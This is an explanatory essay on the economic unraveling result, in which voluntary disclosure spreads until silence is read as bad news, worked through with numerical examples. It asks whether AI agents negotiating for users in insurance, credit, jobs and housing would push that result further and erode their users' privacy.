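# Will competing AI agents unravel their users' privacy through strategic disclosure?

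## How silence becomes bad news: the unraveling result

Unraveling is a chain reaction in voluntary disclosure. When people can prove facts about themselves, those with good news disclose it. Others then take silence as a sign of bad news, so people with middling news disclose theirs too, and in the extreme case everyone discloses, even though nobody has to. Economists worked out this argument around 1980 for sellers who know more about their goods than their customers do, and legal scholars later applied it to personal privacy. People can now let AI agents search, bargain and buy for them, and these agents may disclose facts and draw conclusions from silence more readily than their users would.

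### A crate of oranges and five job applicants

The standard illustration, a crate of oranges, comes from *Disclosure Laws and Take-Over Bids* (Hart and Grossman, 1980). The law review article *Unraveling Privacy* (Peppet, 2011) retells it step by step. A buyer is looking at a closed crate that holds at most a hundred oranges. If the crate were opened to count them, the fruit would rot before it traveled. The seller knows the number. The law punishes a seller who lies about it but does not require the seller to disclose it, and the buyer will learn the true number on delivery.

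Suppose the crate holds a hundred oranges. If the seller stays silent, the buyer will assume the crate is less than full and offer less, so the seller announces the number and charges the full price. Buyers can work this out, so they conclude that a silent seller has at most 99. A seller with exactly 99 then speaks up too, because buyers would otherwise group that seller with those who have fewer. The same reasoning applies to 98, then 97, and so on down to the seller with a single orange.

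The following terms let us apply the argument to other cases. The seller, who holds the private fact, is the sender. The buyer, who decides what to pay after seeing or not seeing that fact, is the receiver. The sender's type is the value of the private fact, here the number of oranges. Senders who stay silent, or who all send the same message, form a pool, and the receiver has to treat them alike. The receiver makes a negative inference when it lowers its estimate of a sender because the sender stayed silent.

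The steps are easier to check with fewer types, such as five job applicants who are worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to an employer. Each has a certificate that proves the exact figure and can either show it or withhold it. The employer pays each applicant the average worth of the group that applicant appears to belong to.

| Applicants still silent | Pay for staying silent | Who does better by disclosing |
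|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 5 and 4 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | nobody |

At the start, an applicant who stays silent gets 3, which is less than the top two would get by showing their certificates. Once those two disclose, the average of the remaining pool drops to 2, so applicant 3 now has a reason to disclose. When applicant 3 does so, the average falls to 1.5, and applicant 2 discloses too.

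Applicant 2 would have earned 3 if everyone had stayed silent, but earns 2 after freely choosing to show the certificate. That was still the right choice, because by then staying silent would have earned only 1.5. Compared with general silence, applicant 5 gains 2, applicant 4 gains 1, applicant 3 breaks even, applicant 2 loses 1, and applicant 1 loses 2. Total pay is 15 either way, so the applicants as a group have given up their privacy for no extra money, yet none of them could have earned more by individually staying silent.

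Applicant 1 never shows anything, but the employer still knows for certain that this applicant is worth 1, because no one else is left in the pool. This is the most important part of the result for privacy. A right to withhold one's records protects a person only as long as people with better records withhold theirs too.

### The general result

The table uses rounds only to make the reasoning easier to follow. In the formal theory, no one waits for others to disclose first, because the receiver reasons through the whole sequence at once. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, proved the result for buyers who deal with the seller only once. These buyers don't need experience of how silent sellers have turned out, because they only have to work out which sellers would profit from saying nothing.

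Grossman also gave the seller more freedom than the applicants have. Their certificates are simple evidence, which reveals everything or nothing. Grossman's seller has rich evidence and can prove part of the truth, such as a range. Suppose a box can hold anywhere from zero to a hundred apples, and the seller truthfully labels it "at least six". That label would also be true of a box with sixty apples. But a seller with seven would have written "at least seven", since buyers pay more for that, so buyers conclude that the box holds exactly six. They assume the worst quality consistent with the seller's statement. A seller who knows this makes the most favorable true statement available, which reveals the exact number, so being vague protects the seller no better than staying silent.

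Unraveling does not require competition between sellers. Grossman thought full disclosure fairly obvious in a market that good sellers can freely enter, but found it remarkable that a monopolist with rational customers would also disclose fully. The argument therefore applies to privacy even when a single person faces a single insurer.

In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same conclusion for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and may withhold any of them but not misreport them. The salesman earns more when the buyer orders more, and the buyer orders more when the product seems better. Milgrom proved that in every reasonable equilibrium the salesman discloses everything relevant to the order, and he called the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism".

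The proof is short and applies to the five applicants. Let *v* be an applicant's true worth and *w* the pay the applicant ends up with. Any applicant can show the certificate and be paid *v*, so nobody accepts less, and *w* ≥ *v* for all five. The employer pays everyone in a group that group's average worth, so the five values of *w* add up to 15, just as the five values of *v* do. Since nobody is paid less than their true worth and the totals match, nobody can be paid more. So *w* = *v* for everyone, whatever mixture of silences and half-statements the applicants try.

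The same point explains why no pool of two or more types can last. The average value of a mixed group is always below that of its best member, who therefore gains by disclosing. This holds even if nearly everyone in the pool is good. Suppose that 99 of a hundred silent applicants are worth 5 and one is worth 1. Each silent applicant then gets 4.96, so each of the 99 gains 0.04 by disclosing. Once all 99 have disclosed, the remaining applicant gets 1 instead of 4.96.

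If the buyer resolves to ignore whatever the salesman reports, the salesman has no reason to report anything informative. Neither can gain by changing course alone, so game theorists would count this as a weak kind of equilibrium. Milgrom excluded it by requiring the buyer to act in their own interest after any report, even an unexpected one. A buyer with solid proof of quality must then take it into account when ordering, because ignoring it would lose them money.

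Unraveling depends heavily on the receiver's ability to reason. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) examined the common belief that a decision-maker gets the full truth when interested parties compete to supply it. They showed that competition may be unnecessary if the decision-maker is strategically sophisticated and knows which variables matter and what the parties want. Without that sophistication or knowledge, competition is not generally enough, though it can make up for the lack when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

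### What has to be true for everyone to disclose

Sellers often do not behave as the theorem predicts. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a survey of the research, lists the reasons for this among the field's main theoretical issues. Most explanations start from one of the theorem's conditions.

Disclosure has to be verifiable, meaning the sender may stay silent or be vague but cannot lie. Grossman's examples of verifiable facts are a diamond's weight, the medical school a doctor attended and the number of malpractice suits against the doctor. Saying "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world" proves nothing, and neither does a seller's promise that a product will make the buyer happy. Some outside party must be able to check the claim, so that a false one brings a penalty or a refund.

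Unraveling also requires disclosure to take little money or effort from both the sender and the receiver. Grossman pointed out that a doctor might need to give a patient four years of medical training to explain a contribution to the study of ulcers. Even a small fee can prevent disclosure. In the pool of a hundred, each good applicant gained only 0.04 by disclosing, so a certificate fee of 0.05 would have kept all 99 of them silent, and the hundredth would have stayed hidden among them.

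A guarantee can sometimes replace proof. A lawyer may have no easy way to prove their skill, but can offer to charge 1,000 dollars after a loss and 10,000 after a win. Grossman showed that if buyers dislike risk and cannot affect the outcome, they will take anything less than a full warranty as a sign of low quality. Unraveling can therefore happen through the contract terms that people accept or refuse, even if no one shares any documents.

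The receiver must also know that the sender has evidence to show. Milgrom acknowledged that this is a strong assumption, since it means in effect that the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know". In practice, a silent person may have lost the certificate or never had one. A sender's deniability is the probability, as the receiver judges it, that a silent sender has nothing to show. The theorem assumes this probability is zero, and later models relax that assumption.

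The receiver also has to make the negative inference and act on it. An employer who never wonders why an applicant left something out will keep paying silent applicants the average worth of all applicants. Those worth 4 and 5 would still disclose, but the unraveling would stop there.

Finally, every type must prefer that the receiver think better of it. This holds when pay or price moves with each small change in the receiver's estimate. Titova and Zhang (2025) point out in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* that it can fail when the receiver only says yes or no. Suppose the employer offers one fixed wage and hires anyone whose expected worth is at least 2.5. If all five applicants stay silent, their average worth is 3, so the employer hires them all and applicant 5 gains nothing by disclosing. The condition can also fail when a proof reveals more than the sender wants to prove. In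 *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) describe a country that could avert a war by letting inspectors confirm the strength of its army. The inspectors would also learn where its defenses are weak, so the country keeps them out and war breaks out.

Everyone in the insurance market agrees on what makes a driving record good. There is usually no such agreement about a person's religion or home town, and a receiver who can't tell which answers people would be glad to show can't infer anything from their silence.

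### Records and bargaining limits

The private facts discussed so far, such as safe driving, good health or a clean rental history, are ones that people with favorable values want to prove. We will call these facts records. People who bargain also have another kind of private fact, the point at which they would walk away. For a buyer, this is willingness to pay, the highest price the buyer would accept. The unraveling argument does not apply to walk-away points.

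In a simple example, a seller with no costs faces five buyers who will pay at most 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and names a price that each can take or leave. If all five stay silent, the seller does best with a price of 3, which brings in 9 from three buyers; a price of 2 or 4 would bring in 8. Buyer 5 gains 2, buyer 4 gains 1, buyer 3 pays exactly their limit, and the other two don't buy. If any buyer proves their limit, the seller charges them exactly that amount and their gain is zero. Disclosure would therefore leave buyers 4 and 5 worse off and the others no better off, so no buyer has a reason to start the unraveling.

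Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024), in *From Design to Disclosure*, study a general version of this situation. They assume that the sender never strictly gains from revealing everything, because the receiver then shapes the offer to take all the benefit. Full disclosure is still one of many possible outcomes, which also include partial disclosure and none. If the seller assumed that every silent buyer had a limit of 5 and charged 5, buyers would gain nothing from silence and lose nothing by proving their limits. The theory predicts full disclosure for records, but for bargaining limits the outcome depends on what the parties expect of each other. Proving part of the truth, for instance that a limit lies below some figure, can even help a buyer.

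The same document can serve as a record and reveal a limit. A worker may show a payslip to a prospective employer to prove market value, but it also gives the employer a fair idea of the lowest offer that would tempt the worker away. The benefit of disclosure also depends on market power. Ali and colleagues note that when there is only one insurer, a customer who discloses everything receives a contract barely worth accepting. Where insurers compete, a safe driver can show proof to a rival, and the premium should fall toward the true cost of the risk. The employer in the example of the five job applicants likewise paid people what they seemed to be worth, as an employer with competitors must. An employer without competitors could offer each applicant the least they would accept, so the certificates would earn them little or nothing.

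### AI agents as negotiators

An AI agent here means an AI system that searches, negotiates or transacts for a person or firm, called its principal. For example, a user might ask an agent to renew a car insurance policy at a lower price. The agent then requests quotes, answers questions, supplies documents and accepts or rejects terms, without the user approving every message. To do this well, it needs both a record, the user's driving history, and a bargaining limit, the most the user would pay. The insurer may have its own agent to ask the questions and set the price.

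Users of such agents can compete on the same side of a market or on opposite sides. Drivers seeking cheap insurance compete with each other, as do applicants for the same job. When a safe driver's agent discloses a clean record, silence becomes less advantageous for all the other drivers, most of whom will never know about the disclosure. A buyer and a seller are on opposite sides, and the danger for each is that the other's agent learns the worst price they would accept. Classic unraveling occurs among rivals on the same side, such as the drivers. Bargaining between a buyer and a seller may also reduce users' privacy, but through a different mechanism.

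DiGiovanni and Clifton applied the theory to computer agents. They call unraveling full when every player discloses its exact type, and partial when at least one player's disclosure rules out some types. In their view, game-theoretic rationality may describe advanced computer agents better than it describes people, and computer systems could become much better than people at making their inner workings understandable to one another. If so, agents would come closer than people do to meeting two of the theorem's more demanding conditions: the receiver knows what evidence the sender holds, and it draws the negative inference when the sender withholds that evidence.

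## The view that agents will complete the unraveling

In 1998, long before AI agents could bargain for people, Richard Posner, an American judge and a leading figure in the economic study of law, found it hard to see how legal protection of privacy could avoid being futile. Peppet credits Posner as the first to connect unraveling with privacy. A person who can prove to a health insurer that they don't smoke will pay a lower premium, and a worker who can prove diligence will earn more. Posner reasoned that such people will disclose these facts, and that others will then infer the discrediting facts about everyone else, even where the law lets people withhold them.

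Posner allowed two exceptions. People may stay silent because disclosure is burdensome for some reason other than a wish to hide, or because the evidence is so easy to fake that nobody believes it. Both depend on technology, so they can disappear.

In *Passions Within Reason* (1988), the economist Robert Frank called the unraveling result the "full disclosure principle". He also gave a looser version, in which observers will often suspect that a thing belongs to a worse category if nothing shows that it belongs to a favored one. This version describes a common habit of mind and doesn't need the exact reasoning that the theorem assumes of a receiver.

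### From sorting to signaling

Peppet's 2011 article explains why a theoretical curiosity was becoming a practical threat. A lender who can't tell whether Alice or Bob will repay a loan can sort them by whatever it can observe, such as past bankruptcies, job changes or a credit score. American merchants and lenders have sorted borrowers this way since the 1800s, first through credit-reporting agencies and later through computer databases and data mining. Privacy scholars call the resulting collection of records about a person the "digital dossier", and for years it was their main worry.

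Alternatively, Alice can signal, which means showing the lender proof that she is a good risk. A bare promise to repay is worthless because Bob can make the same promise. Someone used to have to verify proof by telephoning references and checking tax or employment records, so lenders often found it cheaper to sort.

Peppet saw two developments that made claims easier to prove. Sensors can record what people do, such as a wearable monitor that logs exercise or a radio badge that logs the hours an employee spends at a desk. Digital links can also let others check a claim against its source. A borrower who says she earns 100,000 dollars can let the lender's computer confirm the figure with her employer's.

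Peppet's "personal prospectus" is a metaphor for everything a person could prove in these ways. It would combine sensor data with bank, tax, school, medical, criminal and immigration records, and its owner could share it with a click. Only parts of it existed in 2011. MyBackgroundCheck.com let tenants and job applicants send landlords and employers verified criminal and eviction records, with an optional drug test, and some car insurers gave discounts to drivers who accepted a monitor.

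People with good records would open their prospectus for the money. Others would open it to protect themselves, because the dossier is often wrong. Peppet cites findings that a quarter of credit reports contain serious errors. A lender may confuse one John Smith with another, for example, and verified records would correct the mistake. So even someone who cares a good deal about privacy may have a reason to disclose.

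Once disclosure is routine, a firm can draw conclusions from a customer's refusal to share, without searching their dossier. Peppet writes, "You can be sorted because you do not signal." One of his examples is Global Rainmakers, a company that was installing iris scanners across the city of León in Mexico. Convicted criminals had to enroll, and the company expected everyone else to volunteer for the convenience. An executive, whose company had a commercial interest in selling the scanners, predicted that opting out would put "more of a flag on you" than taking part.

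### How control over data becomes the means of losing it

Most proposals for privacy reform at the time tried to give individuals more control over their data. Some scholars wanted people to own their data as property, some wanted new grounds to sue, and others wanted laws that would make consent better informed. Peppet agreed that control is valuable, but argued that it can't stop unraveling and even makes it possible. For example, a lender can ask Alice to share her bank records only if she controls access to them.

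The same difficulty affects fair information practices, a widely used set of standards that require data collectors to be open about what they gather, keep it accurate and secure, and obtain consent. These standards protect people who don't understand what they are agreeing to, but an applicant in an unraveling market does understand. She discloses because staying silent would leave her worse off, and a clearer consent form wouldn't change that.

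The law professor Frank Pasquale, who reviewed the article for the online journal Jotwell in 2012, agreed that consent means less when people have to compete by revealing their past. He described a tipping point at which so many people have volunteered information that the rest must follow or look as though they have "something to hide". The theorem has no tipping point, because in it nobody waits for others to go first. Pasquale's version is probably closer to how landlords and employers behave. It also gives anyone who hopes to intervene some time while refusing still does people little harm.

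### What one person's disclosure costs the others

Privacy law has generally treated voluntary disclosure as harmless because the person agreed to it. Peppet objects that this ignores the effect on everyone else in the pool. He heard from one female student that another was telling every interviewer she didn't want children in the next five years. The first student felt that she now had to say something similar, or employers would misread her silence.

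To see the size of this effect, suppose the five job applicants disclose one at a time, starting with the best. They are worth 1 to 5 to the employer, who pays each group its average worth.

| Who discloses | Their own gain | Loss to each person still silent | Total loss to the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Since total pay stays at 15, every gain comes out of the pay of those who are still silent. Applicant 1's pay is cut four times, from 3 down to 1, without Applicant 1 agreeing to anything, and no one who discloses has to take the others' losses into account.

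The pay figures leave out the loss of privacy, which can make the group worse off. Suppose each applicant would give up 0.4 in pay to stop the employer learning their exact worth. All four would still disclose, since the smallest gain in the table is 0.5. The employer would then know the exact worth of all five, including applicant 1. Together they would lose privacy they valued at 2 and get no extra pay.

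A serious reply is that applicant 1 was earning 3 for work worth 1, at the expense of applicants 4 and 5. Peppet makes this objection using bad drivers who free ride on safe ones, and concedes that a rule shielding the least healthy diabetics would take discounts away from the most careful. Disclosure moves money from some people to others, and whether the losers have a fair complaint depends on the trait. The case for protecting them looks much stronger for an inherited illness than for a habit of speeding.

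The result also depends on the sum being fixed. If the employer used the certificates to put people in jobs that suited them better, there would be more to share. Disclosure can also shrink the total. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) ran simulated auctions in which AI agents played three buyers and three sellers. The agents knew either all the exact buyer values and seller costs or only how they ranked. With exact figures, agents based on Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 64.1% of the possible gains from trade, down from 94.6% when they knew only the rankings, as full disclosure pushed up price demands and trades failed. This isn't unraveling, because the experimenters imposed the disclosure and it concerned bargaining limits.

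The student's story doesn't fit the theorem exactly either. Nobody can prove that they don't want children, so a strictly rational employer would ignore the claim. The student felt pressure to make it anyway, and Peppet notes that such pressure might push people to distort the truth as well as share it. People may therefore feel social pressure to disclose facts that the formal argument doesn't cover.

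### Why the known limits gave Peppet little comfort

Peppet thought unraveling was uncertain, and expected it to be slow and uneven because the cost of proof would fall faster in some markets than in others. But after reviewing the known obstacles, Peppet concluded that most would do little to preserve privacy.

Social norms can limit disclosure. Posner uses the example of physical beauty. If the theory worked everywhere, attractive people would wear as little as possible and anyone in a coat would look suspicious, but a norm against nudity prevents this. Peppet thinks norms work best for facts that make good gossip and less well for facts that are worth money, because somebody always wants to be free to use those.

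Receivers may also overlook what silence means. Consumers often make this mistake, but Peppet expects insurers, lenders and employers to notice. As a result, firms can unravel their customers' privacy without facing the same pressure from those customers.

Another obstacle is that a silent sender may not know the fact, like a seller who has never counted the oranges. Peppet answers that this rarely applies to personal information. An insurer knows that its customers know how much junk food they eat, and an employer knows that its workers know whether they were at their desks.

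This answer is weaker than the others, because knowing a fact is different from having evidence of it. Few people in 2011 could have documented their diet, so an insurer could conclude very little when a customer didn't. An insurer could conclude more if customers had AI agents that could read years of grocery receipts in their email.

### From people to agents, condition by condition

Peppet wrote before such agents existed, so his argument needs further steps to apply to them. In the closest recent discussion, *Agentizing Privacy Preferences Without Privatizing Data Protection Policy*, Pasquale and Carter (2025) imagine an agent that learns its user's privacy preferences in a short interview and then automatically turns down objectionable data terms. They fear that companies that profit from data might promote lenient agents through the app stores, and that sensible individual choices might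 add up to a collective loss. For example, a bank customer might let the bank's app track her activity in other apps in return for a small discount. Once enough customers agree, what the bank learns about their lives is worth far more than the discounts it gave them.

In that example, the bank profits from combining many people's data. Pasquale and Carter do not take Peppet's further step, in which a customer who refuses to share her data pays more because the bank thinks worse of her. That step would be a problem for the protective agent they hope for, because each time the agent declined to share a record, the bank would group the user with the other customers who stay silent.

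Of the conditions for unraveling, recent economics most directly supports the one that proof is easy to provide. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) argues that agents make it easier to search, communicate, contract and verify identity. It is a modest inference that they will also make it easier to assemble personal records. One of the paper's examples, reported in MIT IDE's *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets*, is an agent that finds and secures an apartment. A person might gather rent receipts, payslips and a reference for one or two landlords, but an agent could do it for forty in an afternoon.

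The documents that agents gather must also be verifiable, however. Software that can fetch a payslip can also produce a convincing fake, and Posner's second exception then applies. Agents complete the prospectus only where an employer, bank or university signs its records or answers queries about them. Peppet saw this problem in 2011 and asked who would pay for such systems, a question that agents make more pressing but don't resolve.

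Agents can also ask for evidence every time. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (2026) treats a buying agent's caution as a policy that its user delegates to it, such as a limit on the seller's markup or a demand for more evidence before it accepts an offer. The paper predicts that verification will come first in relationships that are frequent or valuable. It focuses on sellers proving how they set their prices, but a landlord's or insurer's agent could presumably apply the same kind of policy to people, requesting the same ten documents from every applicant with almost no effort.

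The theorem doesn't require anyone to ask for information, but in practice a question makes silence much easier to interpret. A tenant who never mentions her rent history may not have thought of it, but that can't explain her silence if her agent receives a request for it and declines. The paper's original case, which concerns disclosure by sellers, is better news for consumers. If their agents routinely demand proof from sellers, silence will start to count against firms too, and Peppet's result will become less lopsided.

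Deniability, the chance that a silent person has nothing to show, should fall as agents gain access to more accounts. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* says that agents may require login credentials, financial records, health information and message histories, and that wider access makes an agent more useful. Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* also links an agent's usefulness to its access to data. *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026) points out that even an agent buying headphones has to know something about its user to choose well. None of these sources says that receivers will count this access against silent users. But if an insurer knows that most agents can open their users' bank and medical records, it has less reason to believe that a particular agent has nothing to send.

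Users can still decline to connect an account, and a receiver usually can't see which accounts an agent can open, so users keep some deniability. That may not last, because an agent with few connections could prove it has few to explain why it didn't disclose a record. People who could have connected their records but chose not to would then face questions about that choice, and the unraveling would have shifted from records to permissions.

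If users pick the agent that gets them the best price, and showing a clean record gets a better price, then competition will make agents that disclose more common, even if their users never think about privacy. This is also an inference, and the evidence that users will pick the agent that gets the best price is mixed. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which Claude models bought and sold used goods for 69 of the company's employees. In some versions of the market, participants were randomly assigned either the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12.

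The participants hardly noticed the difference, rating the fairness of the two models' deals at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. If people can't tell which agent serves them better, they can't reward it. But insurance premiums are easier to compare than assortments of secondhand goods, and developers can measure performance even when users can't. The lenient agents that worry Pasquale and Carter would spread differently, since they need only a prominent place in an app store.

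The remaining condition is that receivers draw the right conclusion from silence. Peppet could rely on insurers and lenders having the expertise to do so. Their agents might apply that expertise even to transactions too minor for a human analyst, but this assumes that an AI model reasons about a missing document as a skilled underwriter would. Only experiments can show whether it does.

If all these steps hold, agents would also increase the scale of the harm to others. The student at the job interviews chose only for herself, but a developer who sets a popular agent to share favorable records by default makes that choice for all the agent's users at once. That setting would also change what silence implies for people who use a different agent or none, and Applicant 1 would lose out as a result.

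### How far agents negotiate for people today

All of this assumes that agents deal with other parties on a large scale. By late 2026, many of the conditions for this existed. Alavi and Nozari reported in April that the major AI companies had released shopping agents for consumers, and that payment frameworks for agents and protocols for communication between agents had also recently appeared. Stanford HAI lists open-source agents such as OpenClaw and Hermes Agent. People are also used to taking financial advice from AI. Erdogan and colleagues cite a 2025 Lloyds Banking Group survey in which 56% of British adults had used AI to help manage their money in the previous year. Users who take advice still make the final decision, so the figure measures willingness to share financial questions with AI more than willingness to let it bargain.

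Real examples of agents negotiating are easier to find on the business side. Erdogan and colleagues note that Walmart uses automated negotiation with its suppliers. Their example of a marketplace where customers' agents meet businesses' agents is Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace, which is a simulation.

Project Deal went further, because agents represented both sides and the goods were real. For one week in December 2025, the agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals in Anthropic's chat system without human approval. In the version whose deals were honored, they made 186 deals worth a little over 4,000 dollars. Afterwards, 46% of the participants said they would pay for such a service. The participants were Anthropic employees who had volunteered and received a budget of 100 dollars each from the company, so the figure is weak evidence about the general public. Anthropic called the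 experiment a pilot, said it did not reflect how agents should operate in the real world, and noted that legal frameworks for such agents did not yet exist.

The private facts that participants in Project Deal gave their agents were mostly bargaining limits, such as what they hoped to get for a bicycle or would pay for a snowboard. The unraveling argument does not cover facts of this kind. Peppet's argument applies to insurance, credit, jobs and rented homes, where a good record earns better terms. Project Deal and Walmart's system have so far automated trade in goods, and nobody in Project Deal needed a medical history or a clean driving record to buy something.

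## The view that unraveling will stop part way

Even where a good record earns better terms, some people may be able to stay silent without losing much. Economists and accounting researchers have modeled this since the early 1980s, mostly to explain why company managers keep some news from investors. Each model describes an obstacle that stops unraveling before it reaches those with the most unfavorable information. If AI agents shrink that obstacle, researchers can use the same model to estimate how many people would still stay silent.

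To compare the obstacles, suppose that types are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that a driver of type 0.8 is safer than 80% of drivers, and that the receiver pays each sender their expected type. Senders above some threshold *T* disclose, and those below it stay silent. The silent senders' types average *T*/2, so each of them is paid *T*/2. With no obstacle, a sender at the threshold would get *T* by disclosing, which is more than *T*/2 whenever *T* is above zero, so the threshold falls to zero.

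### When disclosure costs something

Jovanovic (1982), in *Truthful Disclosure of Information*, and the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia, in a 1983 paper, made disclosure costly. Let *c* be the cost. A sender at the threshold must do equally well either way, getting *T* − *c* from disclosure and *T*/2 from silence:

*T* − *c* = *T*/2, so *T* = 2*c*

With a disclosure cost of 0.1, the bottom 20% of senders stay silent and get 0.1 each. A sender of type 0.15 who disclosed would get 0.15 minus the cost, or only 0.05. If the cost falls to 0.01, only the bottom 2% stay silent. If it rises above 0.5, everyone stays silent, because even the best type can gain only 0.5 over the average by disclosing.

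The cost need not be a fee. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, which derives the general versions of these results, includes the effort of producing and verifying information and the harm done when competitors learn it. For a tenant, *c* might include an afternoon spent finding payslips and how much the tenant minds the landlord seeing them.

The cost can also change over time. Zhu, in lecture slides on Verrecchia's paper, suggests that this might explain why companies delay some accounting reports. As news ages, it becomes less useful to competitors, so the threshold drops and managers release figures they had held back. Better evidence also lowers the threshold. Richardson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, summarizes Verrecchia's later result that withholding harms a company more when its information is more precise. A driver whose sensor logs every trip would therefore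 find it harder to withhold that data than a driver with only a rough estimate of annual mileage.

As with the five job applicants, disclosure doesn't raise senders' total pay, so as a group they lose whatever they spend on it. At a cost of 0.1, 80% of senders disclose, and the average loss across all senders is 0.08. Smith notes that a company would prefer to commit in advance to never disclosing. Jovanovic concluded that markets produce more disclosure than is best for society and that the best policy would be to subsidize sales without disclosure. Jovanovic also urged caution, because the result seems to depend on assuming that nobody can lie.

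However, a positive disclosure cost does not always stop unraveling. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) gives a counterexample in which extreme types are fairly common. Types follow the Laplace distribution, a bell-like curve with thick tails, scaled so that they lie 1 away from the middle on average. For any threshold in the lower half, the types below it average exactly 1 less than the threshold. A sender at the threshold therefore gains 1 by disclosing, before the cost, so no cost below 1 can stop the unraveling. Something similar could happen among tenants if a few of the silent ones were likely to wreck the building.

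Costs also matter more when many people could disclose. Cheong and Kim (2004), in *Costly Information Disclosure in Oligopoly*, found that firms' disclosure of quality disappears as the number of competitors grows without bound, however small the cost of disclosing. Their firms sell to consumers, so the result does not carry over directly to job applicants, but one applicant among hundreds may also doubt that a certificate is worth the trouble.

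Several parties may also hold evidence about the same person, as a tenant and a former landlord do. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, showed that when disclosure is costly, each source reveals less if the other reveals more. Lower disclosure costs can then leave the receiver worse off. The effect reverses when hiding information costs money. Their example is the 70 million dollar fine that the US road safety agency imposed on Honda in 2015 for failing to report death and injury claims.

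### When there may be nothing to show

Managers withhold some information that would cost their company almost nothing to release, such as forecasts of annual earnings. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, explains this with a model in which investors can't be sure that a silent manager has any news. Managers with bad news can therefore stay silent and pass for managers who have no news. Jung and Kwon (1988) developed the idea further in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*.

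Suppose that a share *p* of senders have no evidence and no way to prove that they have none. Their average type is 1/2, since lacking evidence reveals nothing about them. The silent group consists of these people and the evidence holders below *T*, who make up (1 − *p*)*T* of all senders and average *T*/2. Disclosure is free, so a sender at the threshold is indifferent when the average of the whole silent group equals *T*:

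[*p*/2 + (1 − *p*)*T*²/2] / [*p* + (1 − *p*)*T*] = *T*

Multiplying out and collecting terms gives *p*(1 − *T*)² = *T*². Taking square roots gives √*p*(1 − *T*) = *T*, and therefore:

*T* = √*p*/(1 + √*p*)

If a quarter of senders have no evidence, the threshold is 1/3. Half of the silent group then has no evidence and averages 1/2, while the other half has poor evidence and averages 1/6, so the whole group averages 1/3. If only 1% of senders have no evidence, evidence holders below about 9% can still stay silent.

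| Size of the obstacle | Evidence holders who stay silent if it is a cost *c* | Evidence holders who stay silent if it is a share *p* without evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 50% | 33% |
| 0.1 | 20% | 24% |
| 0.01 | 2% | 9% |
| 0.001 | 0.2% | 3% |

A cost can't be compared directly with a share of people, so the useful comparison is down each column. When the cost falls by a factor of ten, so does the silent share. If *p* is already small, reducing the silent share that much requires *p* to fall by a factor of about a hundred, because people without evidence are worth 0.5 on average, far more than the people hiding among them, and even a few noticeably raise the silent group's average.

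This protection harms people who have no evidence. Their average value is 0.5, but they receive one third when *p* is 25% and only 0.09 when *p* is 1%. As record keeping spreads, a recent immigrant with no local rental history would therefore look increasingly like someone with a bad one. Deniability never protects anyone of above-average type, because the threshold is always below the mean.

Smith adds that *p* can include managers who don't care about the price. In a market for personal data, these might be people who refuse to share records on principle. If they made up 5% of users and their records were similar to everyone else's, the 18% of other users with the worst records could stay silent too. But refusers would each get 0.18, when they would average 0.5 by disclosing, so they would have to care a great deal about the principle.

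People often can't prove that they have nothing to disclose. A seller who has never counted the oranges in a crate can't prove that he hasn't, and a tenant can show a bank account but would struggle to show that no other account exists. In *Strategic Information Revelation*, Okuno-Fujiwara, Postlewaite and Suzumura (1990) studied which statements people must be able to certify for all private information to come out.

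Bertomeu and colleagues found a way around this in theory. A sender with no evidence could publicly throw away 0.5, the full average value, and the receiver would then pay 0.5. A sender of type 0.2 would not copy this, because it would end up with nothing, whereas disclosing would bring it 0.2. But the sender who truly has no evidence also ends up with nothing, and Bertomeu and colleagues doubt that senders would settle on this arrangement.

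Receivers may also not know what kind of evidence to expect. Peppet gives the example of restaurants that did not disclose their health inspection reports. Customers did not seem to realize the restaurants had these reports, so they drew no conclusion from not seeing them.

### When the receiver draws no conclusion

Other models keep the sender's evidence the same but change how the receiver uses it. Suppose that a share *k* of receivers are naive and value every silent sender at the overall average of 0.5. A sender who doesn't know which kind of receiver to expect is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent at the threshold *T* where *k*/2 + (1 − *k*)*T*/2 = *T*, which gives *T* = *k*/(1 + *k*). If a quarter of receivers are naive, the bottom 20% of senders stay silent. If 1% are naive, only about the bottom 1% do. Experiments can estimate the actual share of naive receivers.

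Even a receiver who understands the logic may not know how far to mark someone down for silence. The economist Alan Mathios, whose work Peppet discusses, pointed out that a harmful ingredient has no natural upper limit. If every product with less than ten grams of fat carries a label, an unlabeled one could contain eleven grams or far more, so Mathios thought buyers might not be able to tell very bad products from moderately bad ones. In the model of Bertomeu and colleagues, by contrast, receivers know how common the extreme cases are and mark silence down severely. Whether extreme cases make silence safer or riskier therefore depends on whether receivers have good statistics, which insurers usually do.

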